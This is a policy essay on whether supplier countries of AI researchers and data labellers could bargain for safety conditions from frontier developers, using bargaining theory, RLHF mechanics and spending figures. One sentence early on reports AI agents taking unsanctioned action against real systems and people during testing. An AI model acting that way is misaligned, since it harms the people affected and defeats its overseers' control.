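# Can countries that supply AI workers and researchers use that supply to influence frontier AI developers?

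## What would it mean to make the supply of workers conditional on AI safety?

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many of their researchers and engineers grew up elsewhere and moved to the United States to study or work, and India is one of the main countries they came from. Other workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere, mostly working from their home countries, label, write, rank and check the material that developers use to train and test models. Since developers need both groups, the governments of these supplier countries might in principle allow the supply of workers to continue only if a developer meets certain conditions, such as testing its models properly or agreeing to stop at some level of danger.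 No government appears to have tried this.

### Who draws the lines now

Much of the argument over safe development concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards, delay release or stop. The usual example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers mostly write these thresholds themselves, in published safety policies that they can later revise.

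Governments have tended to use a cruder threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas the developer knows the size of a training run beforehand. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Even France and Canada do not, because Mistral and Cohere fall below the threshold on estimated computation.

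Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle powers" for countries that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. These countries have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Those models can still cause harm within their borders. For example, whether a model will produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever people use it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The Institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

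The other worry is access to frontier models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

Ordinary legislation has so far given these countries little influence over frontier developers. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample, but those drafts are a long way from being enforced against a company in San Francisco. This makes it appealing to look for something that developers need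 from these countries, such as workers.

### Two supplies, with different governments in charge

Researchers and engineers mostly move to where the work is. The developer hires them directly, and they live under the visa rules and employment law of the receiving country, usually the United States. Their home government is not a party to these arrangements. Their movement does matter to American developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the United States as notably vulnerable to losing AI talent, and reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent decline in 2025 alone. But Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, traces the threat to America's foreign talent base to layoffs and tighter visa policy, which are American decisions rather than decisions by supplier countries.

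Data workers stay in their own countries and send their work abroad. Much of that work is used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred.

Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes two routes by which data work reaches workers in the Global South. The first is through outsourcing firms, which employ people to do tasks for a client. OpenAI, for example, contracted Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label text that would help limit harmful outputs. The second is through task platforms, websites that give paid tasks to individual contractors in any country where the platform accepts workers. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) concludes that this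 arrangement is best understood as the same outsourcing and offshoring found in other global industries.

If so, a supplier government has roughly the same powers over data work as over call centres. It can regulate and tax an outsourcing firm that employs people in the country, but it has less direct power over the frontier developer, which is only the firm's client. If the work goes through a task platform, there may be no local employer to regulate. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) points out that researchers know less about outsourcing firms than about platforms, which is a problem because the firms are the easiest part of the system for a government to regulate.

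### What a government could ask for

A safety condition would require a developer to test, secure, disclose or release its models in certain ways in return for a continued supply of workers. Writers on AI governance have worked out most of the possible conditions, but nearly always for use with another source of leverage, such as access to advanced chips.

- Testing before release, by somebody other than the developer. Belfield would eventually let regulators refuse a release until the company had run more tests or added safeguards. A supplier country might settle for seeing the results.
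- A risk assessment before a large training run begins. Belfield's model is the "safety case" that nuclear plants require, a structured argument that the thing is acceptably safe.
- Reports of serious incidents, sent to the supplier government as well as to the developer's home regulator. Existing regimes tend to leave out near misses, Schwab and colleagues find, so a duty to report those would add something new.
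- Published capability thresholds, ideally with notice before the developer loosens them.
- Protection of the trained model against theft. In 2024 Belfield judged that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.
- A pause rule. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, propose that India require developers to halt a large training run if the model shows significant capabilities together with misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with human values.

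Under the pause rule that Abungu and colleagues proposed, anyone wanting to train a large model on India's government-sponsored supercomputers would have to accept the rule. A labour condition would also need to make access to an input depend on the developer's conduct, but the Indian government controls who uses its supercomputers more directly than it controls who employs Indian workers.

Some of these would be harder to check than others. Anyone can read a published threshold, but judging whether a developer tested a model well takes expertise and access. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on what it finds.

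Demands about the workers' own pay and treatment are a separate matter, though they are sometimes also called "AI safety". *Darling, I don't have a dream job. I don't dream of labour*, from the Global Center on AI Governance, recounts an April 2026 workshop in Nairobi that treated the health and wellbeing of data workers as part of AI safety. The Data Labelers Association of Kenya, whose president Joan Kinyua gave an interview to the AI Now Institute, campaigns for recognition and fair treatment. Such grievances have support from Oxford's Fairwork project, which surveyed more than 700 platform workers and found that none of fifteen platforms did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. But a developer could double wages and pay for counselling and still release an untested model.

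The two agendas overlap on non-disclosure agreements. Sajjad (2025), in *Securing US AI Supply Chains*, calls for a ban on agreements that stop data workers from talking about abuse. Without them, workers could presumably also talk about dangerous behaviour they had seen in a model.

### What writers on middle powers count as leverage

Leverage is the ability to win a concession by credibly threatening the other side with a greater loss than conceding would bring. Most writers on middle powers and AI look for it in physical goods that few countries can make. Chatham House points to the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines for printing chips, and to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures chips for Nvidia. It also suggests that energy may give middle powers their highest potential leverage in building their own AI systems. Chatham House treats talent as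 something countries lose and should try to keep through scholarships, visas and shared doctoral schools, and does not discuss withholding it to win concessions.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, a post for Cambridge's Bennett School, Liu (2026) lists talent last among supply-chain inputs, after energy, raw materials, chips, cloud computing, capital, data and markets. But Liu's examples of leverage are lithography machines, purified silicon and an American law that applies to data on US-owned servers abroad. Liu also gives an example that ought to worry any supplier, in which Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019 and South Korea responded by building up its own producers.

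Anton Leicht writes on AI policy for middle powers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise him, using these countries' domestic regulation to constrain frontier development was always a marginal strategy and is now counterproductive, while governing how people deploy the models is more tractable. He thinks middle powers can bargain with assets that become scarcer as machine intelligence becomes cheap, such as industrial capacity, robotics and parts of the chip supply chain. He warns them against relying on knowledge services that the great powers could replace or bring home at low cost. He has advanced economies in mind and doesn't discuss data labelling there, but it fits that description well.

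Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and memory chips that the American industry cannot easily do without. Even so, Brookings argues that they should not use this as leverage, because doing so would invite a confrontation with Washington.

Leicht wants countries to use their leverage to get reliable access to frontier models, and Brookings wants them to use it to avoid subordination. A government that took their advice would probably ask for computing power or model access well before it asked for a pause rule. Belfield comes nearest to the question in a footnote. He notes that under the Convention on Biological Diversity, countries in the Global South obtained a share of benefits in exchange for genetic resources, and that something similar might be possible for AI. He leaves the question of how much bargaining power those countries would have to further research.

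### The case for using labour

Proposals to use labour as leverage over AI safety are very rare. Sajjad, a recent graduate writing for the John Quincy Adams Society, a foreign-policy network, warns that "data embargoes" emerging in Kenya and India could deprive American models of data. But her evidence consists of rules on where companies store and process data, and the remedies she proposes are labour standards. Abungu and colleagues come closest to a worked proposal, suggesting that supplier countries raise the minimum wage for data work, require more psychological support, and tax labelling firms more heavily. They reason that developers would not want to release badly misaligned models, and that RLHF was arguably the best known method of alignment in 2023, so making RLHF more expensive would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

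Abungu and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. Developers may be rich enough to absorb the cost, other training methods may displace RLHF, and governments might need aid or loan conditions before they would accept the economic damage. The first objection looks close to decisive. The paper cites pay of 13 to 16 dollars a day for Sama's labellers in Kenya. If 100,000 people did such work for frontier developers 250 days a year at the upper rate, their wages would total 400 million dollars. Brookings reports that capital spending by five American technology companies will probably exceed 700 billion dollars in 2026. Doubling the labellers' wages would add less than 0.1 percent to that. Clients pay outsourcing firms more than the wage, and specialists cost far more, but the total labour bill would have to be over fifteen times larger for doubling it to add even one percent.

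A second problem is that a wage floor or a tax applies equally to careful and careless developers, so no developer can avoid it by improving its safety practices. It might even do harm, because RLHF is part of how developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and they might buy less of it if the price rose.

A better version would drop the surcharge and offer labour on present terms to any developer that meets the condition, and none to a developer that refuses. Stopping work altogether threatens a bigger loss than a higher wage does, because it can delay a model by weeks even when the labour itself is cheap. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, by the newsletter writer guywj, sets two tests for data as a bargaining asset that also apply to labour. The buyer must need to keep coming back, and a single institution must control access. Ukraine's drone footage passes both, since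 the war constantly makes old video obsolete and a centre in the defence ministry can revoke access. Human feedback does reasonably well on the first test, because each round of fine-tuning needs fresh data, at least until models need less of it. It does badly on the second, because the workers are spread over many firms, platforms and countries.

The best argument for trying anyway is that developers could easily meet some of the demands. Those that already publish thresholds and test results would only be promising to continue, and the supplier country would gain a way to penalize them for stopping. Even modest leverage might be enough for that. A pause rule would be harder to secure. A developer that believes it is in a race will give up a great deal to keep control over whether it pauses, and moving its data work to another country may be a small expense by comparison.

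## What gives a supplier the power to set conditions?

Even a small cost of moving work elsewhere gives the supplier something to bargain with. If moving its data work would cost a developer a few tens of millions of dollars, the developer should accept any safety condition that costs less than that. It is harder to estimate the cost of moving and to judge whether a government could credibly threaten to impose it. Economists and sociologists have studied the general version of this problem since the 1940s.

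### Dependence on both sides

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller trading partners in south-eastern Europe because it could stop the trade. The more a country gains from trade, the more it loses if the trade stops, and the loss is worse if the country needs a long time to adjust. Trade also creates groups whose living depends on it, and they lobby their own government to stay on good terms with the partner. Germany came to buy more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for a percent or two of Germany's trade, so a stoppage would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

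A country that sells data work is usually in Bulgaria's position. A contract that employs a thousand people in Nairobi is a minor item in the budget of a company in San Francisco. The outsourcing firm that holds the contract would probably be the first to lobby against a stoppage.

The sociologist Richard Emerson turned a similar idea into a definition. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without specifying over whom. In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B can provide. It falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, and the same holds in the other direction:

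- power of the country over the developer = dependence of the developer on the country
- power of the developer over the country = dependence of the country on the developer

Emerson measures one party's power over another by how much of the other's resistance it could overcome, whether or not it ever tries. A supplier government's power over a developer is therefore measured by the most burdensome safety condition the developer would accept to keep that country's workers.

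Emerson also describes four ways an unequal relation can become more equal. Here, the country could come to need the income less, or find other buyers for its workers' time. The developer could come to want the work more, or lose its other sources. Emerson links this last change to coalitions. A government can try to reduce the country's need for the income and find other buyers, though both would take years. It has little influence over how much human data developers want.

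He distinguishes all of these from "cost reduction", where the weaker party finds a less painful way to meet a demand and the balance of power does not change. For example, a developer that learned to run the required tests in a week instead of a month might accept a testing condition it had previously refused, although the government had gained no power.

### What each side gets if talks fail

Emerson's equations do not determine what bargain two mutually dependent parties would strike. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave an answer for two bargainers who are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He mentions talks between an employer and a union, and state trading between two nations, as examples. His method starts from what each side would get with no cooperation and counts each side's gain from there. A few assumptions then leave only one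 solution, the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. When both sides can measure their gains in money, the result is an equal split of the total gain. Suppose a deal is worth $100 million in total. If neither side has an alternative, each gets $50 million. If one side could make $40 million on its own, the deal adds only $60 million, so that side gets $70 million (its $40 million plus half of the $60 million) and the other gets $30 million.

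Later theorists found that using an outside option as the no-agreement point in Nash's formula overstates its effect. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe a model in which two parties take turns making offers and either can leave for an outside option. The option changes the deal only if it is better than what its holder would get by staying. Without outside options, two equally patient parties dividing $100 million would get about $50 million each, so an outside option worth $30 million makes no difference. One worth $70 million gets its holder $70 million. For the same two options, Nash's formula would give $65 million and $85 million respectively. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two methods against each other. The prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless a bargainer would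 leave performed well.

A developer's outside option is to hire in another country. If other countries would do the same work for 25% more, even a government that bargains well cannot get the developer to accept higher prices and safety conditions that together add more than 25% to the cost of the work.

Below that ceiling, the more patient side gets more of the gain. In the simplest version of the model, when offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is the other side's discount rate (a measure of how much it minds waiting) divided by the sum of the two rates. If a developer in a race minds waiting three times as much as the government does, the government gets three-quarters of the gain. But workers who live on each week's pay also mind waiting, and they will press their government to settle.

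A supplier's power also depends on whether the work continues during the talks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that Nash's formula is a good guide to the outcome if the no-agreement point is chosen to fit the parties' reasons for settling. If annotators keep labelling while officials negotiate, the developer loses nothing by waiting.

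A supplier government's biggest problem is making its threats credible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein follow Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can commit themselves to a threat. The other side can dismiss it as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. A government that stops its data work loses the income at once, and if the developer hires elsewhere and releases the model anyway, the government gains no safety in return. The developer can foresee this too. A law that suspended the work automatically might make the threat credible, or a government might accept the loss to build a reputation for later disputes.

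Nash's 1950 paper also covers only cases where neither party can affect the other without its consent, but a dangerous model can harm people in a country that never agreed to its release. Nash extended the theory to situations involving threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

### Five tests

These ideas suggest five questions about any supply that a government hopes to use as leverage.

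1. Does the developer depend on the supply? Losing it has to cost the developer noticeable money, time or model quality.
2. Would replacing it take long? The relevant comparison is with the developer's release schedule. A two-month gap matters a lot more if the next model is due in three months than if it is due in a year.
3. Does the government control the supply? Nash's bargainers can each refuse to deal. A ministry that cannot stop people from logging in to a task platform has nothing to refuse.
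4. Can the government bear the cost of withholding the supply? It has to be able to hold out for long enough that the developer believes it will.
5. Can anybody check that the developer complies? Bargaining models usually skip this, because two people who divide a sum of money can count it. A government cannot respond to a broken promise about testing if it never finds out.

A country has almost no leverage if developers can easily replace its workers and researchers or if its government can't control the supply, even if it does well on the other questions. Those questions are more matters of degree. A government that can bear only modest losses might still win a condition that demands little of developers, and some conditions are easy to check.

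### Raising the price

The mildest way for a country to use its labour supply is to make it more expensive, for example through a tax, a wage floor or a rule that raises the cost of each hour. The country then loses some work. How much depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in hours bought for each one percent rise in price.

Let s be the country's share of the developer's data work, σ (sigma) the ease of switching between countries, and η (eta) the elasticity of demand for data work as a whole. A one percent rise in this country's price raises the average price of data work by s percent. The country is now (1−s) percent dearer relative to the average, and buyers respond by moving (1−s)σ percent of its hours elsewhere. They also buy sη percent less data work overall because the average price has gone up. Adding the two effects gives the elasticity facing one country:

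(1−s)σ + sη

Suppose the country has a fifth of the work (s = 0.2), developers can easily switch to other countries (σ = 5), and higher prices would barely cut their total use of data work (η = 0.5). The elasticity is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1. If the country raised its price by 10 percent, it would lose roughly a third of its hours, because 1.1 to the power of −4.1 is about 0.68. If all supplier countries raised their prices by 10 percent together, developers would have no other country to switch to, the elasticity would be 0.5, and the countries would lose about 5 percent of their hours. The table shows these cases and two others, all with η at 0.5.

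| Share of the work (s) | Ease of switching (σ) | Elasticity | Hours lost after a 10% price rise | Change in the suppliers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.1 | 32% | −26% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 8% | +1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.4 | 12% | −4% |
| 1.0 | any | 0.5 | 5% | +5% |

When buyers can switch suppliers this easily, a group of countries would need about 89 percent of the work before raising prices increased its earnings. If switching were hard, one country with a fifth of the work could raise prices and roughly break even. So a government would do better to have workers who are hard to replace than to have a lot of them.

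An older argument seems to favour the suppliers. Alfred Marshall in 1890 and John Hicks in 1932 worked out that a producer's demand for an input responds less to its price when other inputs are poor substitutes, when customers will pay more for the final product, when the supply of other inputs is hard to expand, and, usually, when the input is a small share of total cost. Marshall's example was plasterers, whose wages are such a small part of the cost of a house that a large rise in them hardly changes its price. Labellers' wages are a similarly small part of what developers spend, which is a reason to expect a low η.

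But Hicks added that being a small share of cost protects an input only if customers can switch away from the final product more easily than the producer can switch away from the input. A developer that can easily replace human feedback will do so even if the feedback is cheap.

The rule also concerns data work as a whole, but a single country sells only a small part of it. When σ is larger than η, the elasticity in the formula rises as the country's share falls, so a small share weakens its position. A developer that would hardly notice a higher price for labels would also hardly notice the extra cost of buying them elsewhere.

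### Who would bear a higher price

A developer might not pay much of the increase even if it stayed. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) examines how workers respond to pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where clients post small jobs at a fixed reward. One approach used machine learning to isolate changes in rewards that were plausibly unrelated to other features of the tasks, and the other reanalysed five experiments that randomised payments. Both gave a labour supply elasticity of around 0.1, so a client who cut pay by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of the work. Economists call this employer power monopsony. By the textbook formula, a client who exploited it fully would pay about 9 percent of what an extra unit of work was worth.

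If a country's data workers were equally unresponsive to pay, and developers' demand for their work had the elasticity of 4.1 calculated above, a standard analysis implies that developers would bear about 2 percent of a tax on data work. Workers would bear the rest through lower pay. This estimate is rough because Dube and colleagues measured responses to individual clients on one platform, while many data workers have contracts with outsourcing firms. A minimum wage would stop employers from passing the tax on to workers, but developers would then have more reason to leave. Still, the estimate is an argument against the taxes on labelling firms that Abungu and colleagues suggested.

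*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) is more encouraging for workers. It finds that on platforms for short-term remote work, pay includes significant markups over workers' costs even though job seekers far outnumber jobs, and a survey of the workers supports these estimates. Workers compete less directly than their numbers suggest because they differ from one another and searching takes clients time and effort. This might well apply more to specialist data work, where a developer wants a particular chemist or programmer, than to simple labelling. Such workers would be harder to replace, which helps a supplier government, but withholding their work would also hurt them more, because workers who earn well above their costs have more to lose.

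### Stopping the work

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on data work, 20 percent of it in one country, and replacement workers elsewhere cost 25 percent more. If that country's government stopped all the work, the developer would pay an extra $50 million a year, and the country would lose up to $200 million in income. The country's loss would be smaller if the workers found other jobs or if some of the money was already going to foreign owners.

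The government asks for an extra month of testing before the developer's next release. The developer has revenue of $4 billion a month and expects the delay to cost it 5 percent of one month's revenue, or $200 million. Refusing would cost only $50 million, so the developer refuses. In Emerson's terms, the government has $50 million worth of power over the developer, a quarter of what the delay would cost.

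Several changes to the assumptions would reverse this:

- Losing the workers holds up training. If a month's hold-up costs the developer the same $200 million as a month of testing, refusing now costs $250 million, and the developer should agree. The break-even point is a hold-up of about 23 days.
- The government asks for less. One week of testing would cost about $46 million, slightly less than a year of replacement workers.
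- Replacements cost more. Without any hold-up, they would have to cost twice as much as the original workers for the developer to be indifferent.
- The threat covers more of the work. At a 25 percent premium, the government and its allies would need to control 80 percent of the developer's data work.
- The developer looks further ahead. If the premium lasted more than four years, a single $200 million delay would be the cheaper choice. But a government would presumably want testing before every release, which removes this advantage.

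The hold-up seems the most promising option for a supplier government because it does not require a large share of the work or a cartel. A modest number of workers could be enough if the next stage of training had to wait for their work.

None of these changes affects the $200 million that the country stands to lose. That potential loss influences whether the developer believes the threat. A government that expected the developer to give in within a week would risk about $4 million. One that expected a year of defiance would have to value the safety condition, or its reputation, at about the full $200 million.

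Even if a stoppage would hold up the developer for a month, the government might not get its month of testing. If a stoppage is the no-agreement point in Nash's formula, continuing the work is worth $250 million to the developer and $200 million to the country. An equal split gives each $225 million, so the developer would owe the country a concession worth $25 million, or about four days of delay. Without the hold-up, an equal split would require the country to cut its price by $75 million.

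Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe another version, in which each side loses a fixed sum for every period without a deal and the side that loses less gets nearly all of the gain. The country loses up to about $4 million a week. The developer loses about $1 million a week if it can hire replacements immediately, and about $47 million a week while training is stuck. In this version, the government gets nearly all of the gain during a hold-up and almost none otherwise. The two versions give very different results, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either, but the hold-up improves the government's position in both.

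The condition also depends on the government's ability to check compliance. Suppose the developer in the example agrees to the month of testing because refusing would cost $250 million. Secretly skipping the tests and releasing on time would save it $200 million but cost it $250 million if the government found out, so it has a financial reason to keep its promise only if the chance of detection is above 80 percent. An early release is easy to detect because the date is public. It would be much harder to tell whether a developer that waited the full month had tested seriously.

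## How much do frontier developers depend on data workers in India, Kenya and the Philippines?

The worked examples above assumed that one country does a fifth of a developer's data work. Nobody outside the industry can say how accurate that is for India, Kenya or the Philippines. Public sources show fairly well what the work consists of and who did a small part of it in 2021 and 2022. For later years, there are rough spending estimates, and headcounts that mostly measure something other than this work.

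### Where a model needs people

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it copied from the web. Paid workers are involved mainly after that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have added a lot to this process since, but it is still a good guide to the stages where they use paid workers.

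Some workers only label harmful text, marking passages as violence, hate speech or sexual abuse. The developer trains a detector on these labels. The detector can remove such text from future training data or catch it in the model's output before a user sees it.

Other data workers write the answers a model should give. For InstructGPT, they answered about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had also written, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate their answers.

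Next, a labeller ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons between pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons for OpenAI, ignoring ties.

People can't score every answer a model gives during training, so the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, r. The gap between two numbers sets the probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer:

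P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. One answer recommends cool running water and scores 1.5, and another recommends butter and scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the reward model expects a labeller to choose the water 73 percent of the time. Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose water and 1.31 if the labeller chose butter. Over many comparisons, training shifts the scores to wherever the total penalty is smallest. (InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the choices it learned from were fairly noisy.)

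In the last step, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the version trained on human examples, because a model trained too hard to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

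Developers also pay people to try to get dangerous or offensive answers out of a model, which the industry calls red-teaming. The developer then trains the model to refuse the prompts that worked. More recently, experts have been writing rubrics for grading answers. A doctor might list six things that a good answer to a medical question must mention and assign points to each, and another model can then grade thousands of answers against the list.

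Finally, people judge the trained model's answers. OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

A developer needs data workers before it can fit the reward model, when it wants fresh rankings of the improved model's answers, and when it wants people to attack and judge a version it is about to release. A stoppage at those times could delay the developer enough to give a supplier government real power. At other times, the developer can keep using the labels it already has. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly collected rankings of answers from early versions of the model and only some from later versions, so the second round of ranking was small.

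### Forty contractors and three dozen labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey. In the table of nationalities, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi, 17 percent American and 5 percent each from seven other nationalities, including Indian. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 18 people, of whom four were Filipino, one was Indian and none were Kenyan.

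People often cite this table, but it is weak evidence. Four of the 18 respondents were Filipino. Depending on who didn't answer the survey, Filipinos could have made up anywhere from a tenth to well over half of the whole team. The table also records nationality rather than residence, so Filipinos hired through Upwork may not have lived in the Philippines.

According to the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI gave candidates a screening test, with a soft cut-off at 75 percent agreement with the researchers' own judgements about sensitive text and rankings. Nearly 90 percent of the labellers who answered a survey had a degree, and more than 96 percent of the training data was in English. A second group of labellers, who had not taken the test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as the first group. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of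 the labellers predicted the other labellers' choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the labellers they were trained on. OpenAI seems to have needed careful readers of English, and it could have found them in many places.

Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), a TIME investigation, found that around three dozen Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama labelled toxic text for OpenAI from November 2021. Their labels were used for the detector that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The most junior earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 for having to read toxic text. Three employees said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed these figures, saying that workers were expected to label 70 passages a shift and earned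 $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors. The three contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at that rate, or about ten weeks of work for 36 people. OpenAI said it paid about $150,000 in total because Sama ended the work early.

InstructGPT's labelling can't have cost much more. If each of the 46,000 prompts that needed a written answer or a ranking took half an hour, the contractors worked 23,000 hours, or about fourteen weeks each. At Sama's rate, that would have cost just under $300,000. Even if Upwork and Scale charged three times as much, the total would have been under a million dollars.

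OpenAI could not have made a usable assistant without this work and could easily have paid many times more for it, which strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. But the work occupied so few people that OpenAI would have had little trouble replacing them.

### What developers spend now

Developers spend far more on training data today. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, put their 2025 spending at over $10 billion, the vast majority of it from about five companies. This rough figure comes from investors and industry insiders, because there are no good statistics.

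The best available figure for a single developer is for OpenAI. ForkLog, a news site, reports that the company planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated programs and tasks in which a model practises), and expected that figure to reach $8 billion by 2030. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The planned $1 billion would be about 5 percent of that.

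The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If about five companies account for most of the $10 billion, they spend nearly $2 billion each, twice what OpenAI planned. Either OpenAI buys a lot of data outside that budget or the industry figure is too high. Still, 5 percent of the research budget is not trivial, and it is much more than the Sama contracts were worth. A supplier that controlled all of it would have some bargaining power.

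Little of the recent growth seems to have gone to workers like Sama's, though. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes early vendors such as Scale AI hiring people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, while Mercor was one of the first to recruit highly skilled workers in the United States and pay them large sums. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March to more than $450 million in September 2025. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Companies in this industry contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Both revenue figures include what the companies pay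 their contractors.

The range of pay has widened accordingly. Labelbox, another supplier, says that about a fifth of its contractors earn more than $90 an hour and nearly a tenth earn more than $120, ForkLog reports. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study that the German development agency commissioned from the Aapti Institute, cites pay of $1.50 to $2 an hour for some data workers in the Global South. It also compares the Kenyan workers' pay with the roughly $15 an hour that American contractors earned on tasks for ChatGPT.

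Because of this gap, a country's share of the work depends heavily on whether it is measured in hours or dollars. If a project used nine hours of labelling at $12.50 for every hour of expert work at $90, labellers would do 90 percent of the hours but account for 56 percent of the cost. With equal hours of each, they would account for 12 percent of the cost. Their real cost shares would be lower, because the client also pays a fee on top of the expert's $90. The dollar share is a fair guide to how much more a developer would pay if labellers' rates rose, but a poorer guide to how much it would lose if their work were held up.

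Data-labelling companies depend on their customers more than the customers depend on them. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that, according to financial documents, Mercor relies heavily on revenue from developers of foundation models. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, judges data-labelling companies important to the AI sector but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have cut their spending from time to time. If developers can cut spending across the whole industry, they can presumably manage without one country's share of the work, at least for a while.

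### The text that nobody paid for

None of the spending figures include the largest human contribution to these models, which is the text they are trained on. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thinking, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

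On these assumptions, the text would have cost more than the training run for every model in the study. Kandpal and Raffel summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times as much. The text would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is well outside that range. For three of the ten organisations they studied that train large models, the text would cost more than a year's revenue.

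The wage assumption is low. The same method gives a cost of about $86,000 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million to produce. But replacement cost is an odd measure of what the text is worth to a developer. A company that had to pay for every word would train on less text, and on more of the public-domain and freely licensed text that Kandpal and Raffel discuss, rather than pay to replace everything it now uses.

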